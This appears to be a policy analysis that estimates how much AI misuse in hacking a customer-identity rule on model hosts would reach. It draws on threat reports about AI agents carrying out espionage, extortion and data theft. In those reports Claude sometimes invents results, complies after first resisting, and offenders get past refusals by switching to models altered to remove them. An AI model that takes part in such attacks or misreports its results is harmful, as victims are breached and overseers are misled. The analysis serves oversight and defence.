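Many of the most detailed cases come from Anthropic, so they involve a closed model. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of breaches. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, although it sometimes invented results. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) reports that earlier in 2025 one person used Claude Code to extort 17 organisations, sometimes demanding more than $500,000.

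Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a wider range of offenders, from December 2025 to August 2026. One group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Its activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, which attracted few real readers.

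Google found malware that sends requests to a language model while running. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that one family, PROMPTFLUX, called Google's own closed Gemini model. Decipher's *Google* (2025) reports that PROMPTFLUX was still unfinished and that Google disabled the assets linked to it. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was already using another family, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine in June 2025. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* reports that PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, through Hugging Face's service.

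In July 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an operator in China who used DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own service. The operator tried to attack more than 460 targets. DeepSeek's autonomous attacks didn't fully compromise any of them, but the operator's manual attacks took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had already disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign.

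Acronis' *BOSSAI* (November 2026) describes the self-hosted case. A lone operator in Taiwan used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused to take part in the attacks, so the operator switched to local models modified to remove refusals. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including thefts of medical data. The local models were less effective than the commercial ones and were limited by the operator's hardware.

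| Date | Harm | Model | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Extortion | Claude | Closed model at its developer |
| June 2025 | Espionage malware | Qwen2.5-Coder | Open-weight model at a third-party host |
| September 2025 | Espionage | Claude | Closed model at its developer |
| November 2025 (report) | Unfinished malware | Gemini | Closed model at its developer |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | Espionage, data theft, influence operations | Claude | Closed model at its developer |
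| May 2026 | Attempted break-ins | DeepSeek | Open-weight model at its developer |
| November 2026 (report) | Break-ins, theft of medical data | Altered local models | Self-hosted |

### How detection favours hosted cases

A host's report is the result of several steps:

1. The offender's requests pass through the host's servers.
2. The host's monitoring flags some of them.
3. Investigators link the accounts involved and work out what happened.
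4. The company decides to publish.

When an offender runs a model on their own hardware, the misuse is usually discovered only if a victim notices it or someone finds the offender's files. Even then, investigators have to work out which model was involved and where it ran.

Anthropic said in its 2025 report that it could see only Claude usage, but thought the same patterns probably applied to other leading models. It describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found, so they don't represent ordinary misuse. A host that publishes nothing looks the same as one with no misuse, and Claude's prominence in reported misuse partly reflects how much Anthropic discloses.

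The effect on the totals can be large. Suppose that investigators detect 80% of hosted misuse and 10% of self-hosted misuse, and that 90 of every 100 known cases are hosted. Dividing each group by its detection rate gives the true numbers:

hosted: 90 ÷ 0.8 = 112.5

self-hosted: 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100

The true split is therefore 112.5 to 100, or about 53:47. Only the ratio between the two detection rates affects the result, because doubling both would halve both totals. With the same 90:10 observed split, the true split could be any of these:

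| Hosted cases are this many times as likely to be detected | True split, hosted to self-hosted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90:10 |
| 2 | 82:18 |
| 4 | 69:31 |
| 8 | 53:47 |
| 20 | 31:69 |

Nobody has measured either detection rate, and 80% may be too high for hosted misuse. Anthropic found one Russian influence operation only after a tip from an outside group that investigates the Wagner mercenary organisation. If hosts detect 20% of misuse on their services and investigators find 10% of self-hosted misuse, hosted misuse is twice as likely to be found, and the correction for that difference is small.

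The calculation also counts every operation equally. If the average self-hosted operation did half as much harm as the average hosted one, perhaps because its models were weaker, the hosted to self-hosted split in the example would be 69:31 by harm instead of 53:47.

One well-documented self-hosted case is too little evidence to estimate how many others went undetected. If investigators had a 10% chance of discovering each such operation, and 45 had taken place, there would still be a 5% chance that they found no more than one.

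### Evidence from offenders and victims

Files from the offender's own machines are less biased, because finding them doesn't depend on a host's monitoring. Unit 42 learned of the DeepSeek operation when the operator's agent accidentally put its working files on the open internet. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED story, describes four more groups that had left their servers open. The security company CrowdStrike examined those servers and found that the groups had used mostly Claude models and some DeepSeek models. One group compromised at least 15 organisations in an attack on Argentine health care, and another broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia.

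Including the operator in Taiwan, researchers could examine the offender's own systems in six operations. Five probably relied mainly on hosted models, although the public account doesn't list the models for CrowdStrike's two less skilled groups separately or specify where the DeepSeek models ran. Five out of six is 83%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to almost 100%. The sample also favours offenders who work on servers and forget to restrict access to them, since someone running a model on a laptop at home would be much harder to find.

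Cisco's Talos group has a larger collection of evidence. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that Talos recovered from offenders' computers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these hackers relied mostly on closed models. But Talos collected logs from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which people normally use with hosted models, so its search would miss most offenders who use other software to run local models.

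Evidence from victims avoids the hosts' bias but rarely shows where the model ran. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike tracked 26 attackers using agents in 30 days. Researchers at Microsoft described AI-assisted break-ins to Linux servers in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026). *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) follows several campaigns from traces the agents left behind. A victim's logs can show that commands arrived too quickly for a person to have typed them, but the harness communicates with its model over a separate connection, which the victim doesn't see.

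Malware can be more informative because a program that calls a hosted model has to contain the service's address. But it is a skewed sample, because malware authors have a strong reason not to run the model on the victim's computer, and hosted services are the easiest alternative. PROMPTSTEAL's model, for example, has 32 billion parameters and would take up about 16 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, far too much to install unnoticed on most victims' computers.

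Incident databases don't solve the problem, because they depend largely on published reports. The OECD's database, for example, lists Unit 42's case as *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), with the same date as Unit 42's report. Combining several companies' reports can also count a case twice. VentureBeat describes malware called LAMEHUG that the Russian group Fancy Bear used with a Qwen2.5-Coder model on Hugging Face. Fancy Bear is another name for APT28, so LAMEHUG is almost certainly the same malware as PROMPTSTEAL.

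Research on criminal markets also suggests that hosted models dominate. ThreatDown (2026) found that most "criminal AI" products were disguised mainstream models, resold access to legitimate services, or scams that delivered nothing. Models trained for crime were "vanishingly rare". Rapid7 found open-weight deployments on sale as well as stolen accounts, but those deployments may run on a hosted service.

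This evidence mostly concerns hacking and is much less informative about harms that don't involve breaking into a computer, such as harassment or planning violence with a local model. If the victim never learns that the offender used AI, that use may go unreported.

### Signs of movement between places

The operator in Taiwan is the clearest example of someone moving from hosted to self-hosted models because the hosted ones refused. The operator in Unit 42's case tried Western tools but settled on DeepSeek, probably because it had fewer safeguards. That operator only moved from one hosted service to another. Biasini describes another offender who gave up on a model with safeguards and completed the task on an uncensored one, but it isn't clear where that model ran.

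More offenders could now move to self-hosted models, because most of them don't use the newest models. CrowdStrike found older versions in almost every case, and Anthropic found no hacking on its Fable or Mythos models. The Argentine attacks used Claude Opus 4.5. By mid-2026, the open-weight GLM 5.2 had matched that model on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a hacker who had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could now automate the same work with Qwen 3.6 on local hardware.

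The Taiwan case suggests that this would be harder, at least for someone without a good server. Biasini also found that novices got limited results even from hosted tools, so a weaker local model would probably handicap them more than experts. Safeguards did not force most of the known offenders to move to local models. All four of CrowdStrike's groups got past them. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that Claude at first resisted but later complied.

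Offenders can also hide their identity while using hosted services. The Chinese-speaking group in CrowdStrike's investigation reached Claude through a proxy service in China. In 2026 Anthropic described a hacktivist who broke into at least 14 organisations in a month-long campaign, using only keys stolen from other customers. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. VentureBeat reports that in August 2025 malicious software took over the Claude and Gemini tools of victims at more than 90 organisations. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that other attackers have hijacked models on exposed servers.

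An identity rule would cover the cases involving stolen keys and hijacked tools because the models were hosted, but investigators who traced the account would find a victim. Because the account doesn't identify the offender, someone with a stolen key has little need to buy hardware and accept a weaker model.

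## How much activity a hosted-only identity rule would reach

If every host in the United States and cooperating countries identified all its customers, an identity rule would reach about 84% of API and agent use measured by tokens, and more than 90% measured by spending or by long tasks. Most of the rest runs on Chinese services, not on people's own machines. These figures are upper limits because many hosts know little about their customers, and a credential that a host holds often won't reach the website an agent visits.

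No source covers all four places where an agent's model can run. The table compares the main sources. heise online reported Vercel's token share in October, and Fortune reported Ramp's figure.

| Source | What it counts | Where those models run | Latest open-weight share | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Tokens on its gateway | All hosted places | About two-thirds (November) | High, because customers come to choose between hosts |
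| Vercel | Tokens and list-price spending on its gateway | Closed models, and open-weight models at their developers | Over 70% of tokens (October); 14% of spending (August) | High for tokens, because teams can switch models easily |
| Databricks | Tokens sent to models it hosts | Closed models at a cloud partner, open-weight models at a third-party host | 31% (November) | High, because it omits closed models bought elsewhere |
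| Menlo Ventures | Enterprise use, from a survey | Hosted places, possibly some self-hosting | 19% of tokens, 4% of spending (September) | Unclear; small sample, and Menlo owns part of Anthropic and OpenRouter |
| Ramp | Businesses paying a platform that serves open-weight models | Third-party hosts | 6.1% of businesses that buy AI (July) | Low, because it omits purchases through large clouds |
| Hugging Face | Requests for model files | Third-party hosts and self-hosting, mixed | Not applicable | Inflated by small models and automated tests |
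| SentinelLABS | Ollama servers open to the internet | Self-hosting | Not applicable | Low, because private servers are invisible |
| Threat reports | Misuse that someone detected | All four places | No reliable share | Towards hosted cases, which are easier to detect |

Download counts and server scans are the only direct evidence of self-hosting, and neither measures how many tokens self-hosted models process. The estimates below therefore assume a range for self-hosted use, from 0.3 trillion to 30 trillion tokens a day.

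### What hosts know about their customers

A host can identify an agent's operator only as well as it has identified its own customer. OpenAI has one of the stricter checks. Since April 2025, it has asked organisations seeking API access to some of its most advanced models to verify themselves with government-issued ID. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name.

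In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from places it doesn't serve, such as China. That check works on companies that apply in their own name, but it does little to stop a reseller with a legitimate-looking account. The Chinese-speaking hackers whom CrowdStrike investigated got access to Claude through a proxy service of that kind.

Third-party hosts usually ask for less identifying information. Customers can generally start using an open-weight model at a host such as Fireworks or Together with a payment card and either an email address or a Google or GitHub login. Large customers sign contracts, so the host knows much more about them. The same is true of companies that use models through Databricks or a big cloud provider.

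OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to dozens of hosts, has accepted cryptocurrency as well as cards, and it offers some models free. For a customer who uses only free models, the record may contain only an email address and the internet addresses the requests came from. A rule that required OpenRouter to check identity documents would cover its traffic to all those hosts, including ones the rule couldn't bind directly.

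Chinese services often have more information about their domestic customers than American hosts have about theirs. Chinese phone companies must register each number to a real person, and the large Chinese clouds require an identity document or a business licence before they sell computing services. But the records are in China, so an American investigator would need Chinese authorities' help to use them. Foreign customers face lighter checks. DeepSeek, for example, has let them register by email and pay through PayPal.

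As with Fireworks' corporate customers, even a thorough check may identify only a company that builds the model into its own product. This could apply to a lot of Anthropic's business. Patience cites a Wall Street Journal report that two customers, probably companies of this kind, provided about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

Products that choose a model for each job further complicate the question of who should identify the user. Google's new Gemini agent picks between Gemini and Claude based on quality and cost. Patience argues that whoever makes that choice owns the customer relationship. If so, the duty to identify the user would fall most naturally on the company that sells the agent, even when the agent uses another company's model.

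### Checks on people who rent processors

A rule on model hosts would not cover a customer who rents processors and runs downloaded weights on them. The closest thing to a rule for these customers is a proposal the US Commerce Department published in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and collect their names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have had to do the same.

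The proposal applied to services on which customers can run software they choose. That description fits rented processors much better than model APIs, whose customers can use only the models the host has loaded. The proposal would therefore have complemented a rule on model hosts, with little overlap.

The proposal doesn't seem to have become a final rule. Its identity checks rest on an executive order from January 2021. Its requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers who train certain large AI models came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would instead extend export controls to foreigners who use restricted chips over a network. That would give cloud companies a reason to find out who those foreigners are, though the bill isn't itself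 an identity rule.

Both measures are about foreign customers, so an American who rented a server to run agents would at most have to show that they were American.

### How a credential would reach a website

A website that wants to know whose agent is visiting needs the request itself to carry a credential. The most developed scheme for this is Web Bot Auth, a draft standard that engineers are working on at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets many of the internet's technical rules. It works as follows:

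1. The company behind the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. Before the agent's software sends a request, it uses the private key to sign a few details, including the name of the site it is contacting and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The software attaches the signature to the request, together with the address where the public key can be found.
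4. The website, or a security company working for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

Someone who copied a signed request couldn't use it on a different site, because the signature covers the site's name. The expiry time limits how long they could replay it on the same site. A name alone offers no such protection, since any program can give its name as ChatGPT.

The signature normally identifies the company, not its customer. If an agent from OpenAI tried to buy goods with a stolen card, the shop would learn that the request came from OpenAI. It could then send OpenAI the time and the signature, and OpenAI could look up the account. This keeps customers' names from the websites their agents visit, but tracing a customer depends on the host keeping records and answering requests.

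OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. The agent's browser ran on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI controlled both the private key and the software that sent the requests. Amazon has offered signing for browsers that customers' agents run on its cloud. In both cases, the host controls the machine that runs the harness, or at least the part of the harness that contacts websites.

A coding agent on a laptop is different because the harness on the laptop sends the requests. Anthropic can't safely put its own private key on millions of laptops, because anyone who extracted it could sign as Anthropic. It could instead give each session a short-lived key linked to the customer's account. A user could still remove the signature or attach it to requests unrelated to Claude.

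Sending all the agent's traffic through the host's machines would prevent most of this. But it would also slow the agent down, let the host see every page the agent visited, and cut the agent off from systems reachable only from the user's network. Businesses that let agents work on internal databases would probably refuse the arrangement.

Websites could also turn away automated visitors that don't sign their requests. That would give honest users a reason to leave the signature in place, including self-hosters, who can create keys and publish them on their own sites. But unless somebody has checked who holds a self-made key, it shows only that two requests came from the same party.

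Web Bot Auth also covers only web requests. An agent that logs in to a server through a command line or sends email through an ordinary mail program leaves no Web Bot Auth signature, and many of the break-ins in the threat reports involved such steps.

Nobody seems to have published the share of agent traffic that is signed. A security company such as Cloudflare can count signed requests but can't easily count all agent requests, because an unsigned agent using a normal browser can look much like a person.

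### Three rules compared

Three versions of an identity rule differ in whom they bind:

- **Closed-model developers only.** The rule binds companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with the cloud partners that sell their models.
- **All hosts in cooperating countries.** It also binds third-party hosts such as Fireworks, and any developer that serves its own open-weight models there.
- **All those hosts plus renters of computing power.** Cloud companies must also identify customers who rent processors and run models themselves.

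The estimates assume that the United States and its main allies cooperate and that China doesn't. The next table lists the inputs and marks each assumed number with "(a)". The last two columns convert tokens into spending and long tasks, relative to a token from a closed model.

| Where the model runs | Tokens a day, trillions | Spending per token | Long tasks per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, cooperating country | 270 (a) | 1 | 1 |
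| Open-weight model, host in a cooperating country | 70 (a) | 0.19 | 0.5 (a) |
| Closed model, Chinese service | 30 (a) | 0.19 (a) | 0.5 (a) |
| Open-weight model, Chinese service | 30 (a) | 0.19 | 0.5 (a) |
| Self-hosted model | 0.3, 3 or 30 (a) | 0.19 (a) | 0.25 (a) |

The hosted rows total 400 trillion tokens a day, near the middle of the 270–585 trillion estimated for API and agent use. A quarter of those tokens go to open-weight models, between Menlo's 19% and the 31% that Databricks counted. Chinese services get 60 trillion, which combines the earlier estimate of 53 trillion for API use inside China with an assumed 7 trillion for requests that gateways send there from abroad. Half of the 60 trillion goes to closed models because ByteDance, which keeps its main models closed, had about half of China's public-cloud tokens in 2025.

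The spending ratio of 0.19 comes from Menlo's average prices for open and closed models. Self-hosted tokens are valued at the same rate, since otherwise they would count as free.

The long-task figures are the weakest. On the success curves, open-weight models have a 37% chance of completing a 12-hour task and closed models have a 50% chance, a ratio of 0.74. In the British and American governments' cyber test, Kimi K3 finished the long attack once in ten attempts and the two best closed models averaged about 6.5 times, a ratio of 0.15. The assumed ratio of 0.5 lies between these. Databricks' coding test suggests a higher one, since Le Monde Informatique reports that DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 passed 93.1% of its tasks, more than Claude Opus 5.5 did. However, changes to one company's code may be a poor guide to work that takes a person several days. Self-hosted models get half the weight of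 hosted open-weight ones because most self-hosters run smaller models.

For the rule on all cooperating hosts, with self-hosted use at 3 trillion tokens, the calculation by tokens is

(270 + 70) ÷ (400 + 3) ≈ 84%

and by long tasks it is

(270 + 70 × 0.5) ÷ (270 + 130 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 91%

The results for all three rules assume that each company identifies every customer it is supposed to. For renters, they also assume that half of self-hosted activity runs on rented processors in cooperating countries.

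| Rule | Weighting | Self-hosted 0.3 trillion | Self-hosted 3 trillion | Self-hosted 30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developers only | Tokens | 67% | 67% | 63% |
| | Spending | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| | Long tasks | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| All hosts in cooperating countries | Tokens | 85% | 84% | 79% |
| | Spending | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| | Long tasks | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| Those hosts plus renters | Tokens | 85% | 85% | 83% |
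| | Spending | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| | Long tasks | 91% | 91% | 90% |

If the rule binds third-party hosts as well as closed-model developers, it reaches another 17 percentage points of agent activity, measured by tokens. Extending it to renters adds less than half a point in the central case and under four points at the top of the self-hosted range.

Little evidence supports the assumption that half of self-hosting runs on rented processors. In SentinelLABS's scan, 32% of exposed servers were on the networks of large cloud companies, but those servers mostly ran small models. The share could be higher for large models, because people who need a big server are more likely to rent one. Better desktop computers could lower the share. Muse Spark Open, for example, runs on two Mac Studios, and no cloud company has a record of what happens on those. A rule covering people who rent processors probably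 wouldn't have caught the attacker in Taiwan, who was limited by their own hardware.

The share of harm that the rule would reach can't be estimated in a similar way. On the available evidence, hosted services could account for anywhere from under a third to nine-tenths of misuse cases, depending on how much self-hosted misuse goes undetected.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest at their central values. All results are by tokens.

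| Assumption | Central value | Values tried | Closed-model developers only | All hosts in cooperating countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted tokens a day | 3 trillion | 0.3 and 30 trillion | 67% and 63% | 85% and 79% |
| Open-weight share of hosted tokens | 25% | 19% and 36% | 73% and 56% | 84% and 84% |
| Tokens at Chinese services a day | 60 trillion | 30 and 120 trillion | 71% and 60% | 92% and 69% |
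| Part of the bound activity that carries an identity | All | 30% and all | 20% and 67% | 25% and 84% |

The share of hosted activity that carries an identity affects the result far more than any other factor. The 30% figure is invented, but it could describe a rule that requires a credential with every action that reaches a website. If only 30% of hosted agents' actions left from machines that the host controls, and everyone else removed the signature, websites would receive a credential for a quarter of the activity. A rule that only required hosts to keep records could come much closer to 84%, provided that an email address and a payment card didn't count as identification.

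Whether to count use inside China depends on the purpose of the rule. An American regulator may care little about an agent that a Chinese company uses on Chinese websites. Leaving out the 53 trillion tokens of use inside China raises the reach of the rule on cooperating hosts from 84% to 97%. If self-hosting is near the top of its range, the reach would be 90% instead, and self-hosting would be the main gap.

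Self-hosting would not be the largest gap in the original estimate even if hosted use were at the bottom of its range, 270 trillion tokens a day, and self-hosted use were at the top of its range. In that case, the rule on cooperating hosts would still reach about 77% of activity. Self-hosted use would have to grow to 280 trillion tokens a day to bring the central estimate down to half. Serving that many tokens at the rate OpenAI's chips served its API in March would take about 23 million H100-equivalents, more than the world had at the end of 2025.

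The long-task results depend mostly on the assumed value of 0.5. Closed-model developers alone would account for 93% of long tasks if the value were 0.15, as in the cyber test, and 74% if it were 0.74. The share reached by a rule on all cooperating hosts would change less, from 97% to 88%, because that rule also covers most open-weight use.

### How fast the open-weight share is growing

Percentages are awkward for comparing growth, because a share that starts at 60% can't double. Odds avoid this problem. The odds of open-weight use are the open-weight share divided by everything else, so a share of 20% has odds of 0.25 and a share of 80% has odds of 4. For Databricks, the share went from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November:

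0.073 ÷ 0.927 ≈ 0.079

0.309 ÷ 0.691 ≈ 0.447

0.447 ÷ 0.079 ≈ 5.7

The ratio of open-weight to closed tokens on Databricks therefore grew 5.7-fold in about four months. If closed tokens doubled over those months, open-weight tokens grew 11-fold.

The table compares this growth with that of other series. Vercel's figures run from April to August.

| Series | Start | End | Months | Odds multiplied by |
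|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks, tokens | 7.3% | 30.9% | 4 | 5.7 |
| Vercel, tokens | 11% | 56% | 4 | 10.3 |
| Vercel, spending | Under 4% | 14% | 4 | At least 3.9 |
| Menlo, tokens | 11% | 19% | 12 | 1.9 |
| Menlo, spending | 6% | 4% | 12 | 0.65 |
| Ramp, businesses paying a platform for open-weight models | 4.5% | 6.1% | 6 | 1.4 |

Using Kitson's 13% for April would reduce Vercel's figure from 10.3 to 8.5. That difference is small compared with the gap between the gateways and Menlo's enterprises, where the odds less than doubled in a year. Ramp's figure, which counts customers, has also grown slowly. Much of the growth on the gateways may come from heavy users who moved a lot of work at once.

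Extending these rates gives implausibly fast growth. The four-month average for Databricks combines two months of very fast growth with two later months of none, and the odds fell by about a tenth after September. If the odds instead kept growing 5.7-fold every four months, open-weight models would have 72% of Databricks' tokens by March 2027 and 94% by July.

Growth at Vercel was uneven too. The odds by tokens more than tripled between April and June, then grew 1.4-fold in July and 2.3-fold in August. If heise online's October figure is comparable, they have grown at least 1.8-fold since. According to Vaughan-Nichols, the share was still under 10% in December 2025, so it grew very little in the four months before April.

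The open-weight share of OpenRouter's traffic may have levelled off as well. Open-weight models had about a third of its tokens at the end of 2025. Tunguz puts their June share at 69.1% of the tokens attributed to named models in the rankings, and the estimate for November is about two-thirds. The June and November figures leave out different parts of the traffic, but most of the year's growth seems to have come before the summer.

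Growth comes in bursts because a few releases and price changes cause most of it. On Vercel's gateway, 81% of July's tokens went to models that were not on it six months earlier. The average price fell in July because customers chose different models, and with June's mix it would have been nearly flat. Cawley reported a six-week half-life, so a trend measured over four months spans almost three half-lives. Jev, a specialised model, reached almost 13% of paying teams within a day of its launch. A cheap and capable closed model could take share back just as quickly.

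There are still reasons to expect more growth. Vaughan-Nichols quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, who thinks the shift is only beginning because few large companies have moved and many harnesses still have to be adapted to work with any model. Rauch has a commercial interest in the shift because Vercel sells a service for switching between models, but Menlo's figures do show that enterprises' use of models is still far from that of his customers.

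None of these series measures moves to self-hosting. A customer who started running a model on their own hardware would drop out of the gateway's count. More open-weight use does make self-hosting easier later, since a company that has built its agents around Kimi K3 can download the same model.

The move to open weights still matters a great deal for the narrowest rule, which covers only closed-model developers. Suppose the odds that a hosted token comes from an open-weight model grew 5.7-fold from an assumed one to three. Open-weight models would then account for 65% of hosted tokens. If the total stayed the same and all the new open-weight use was at hosts in cooperating countries, that rule would reach only 27% of tokens, down from 67%. A rule on all cooperating hosts would still reach 84%.

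The result depends on which hosts get the new traffic. If it all went to Chinese developers' own services, even the rule on cooperating hosts would reach only 44%. Vercel's figures give some reason to worry, because its open-weight share through July included four Chinese developers serving their own models. But Databricks' growth was entirely on models that an American company hosts.
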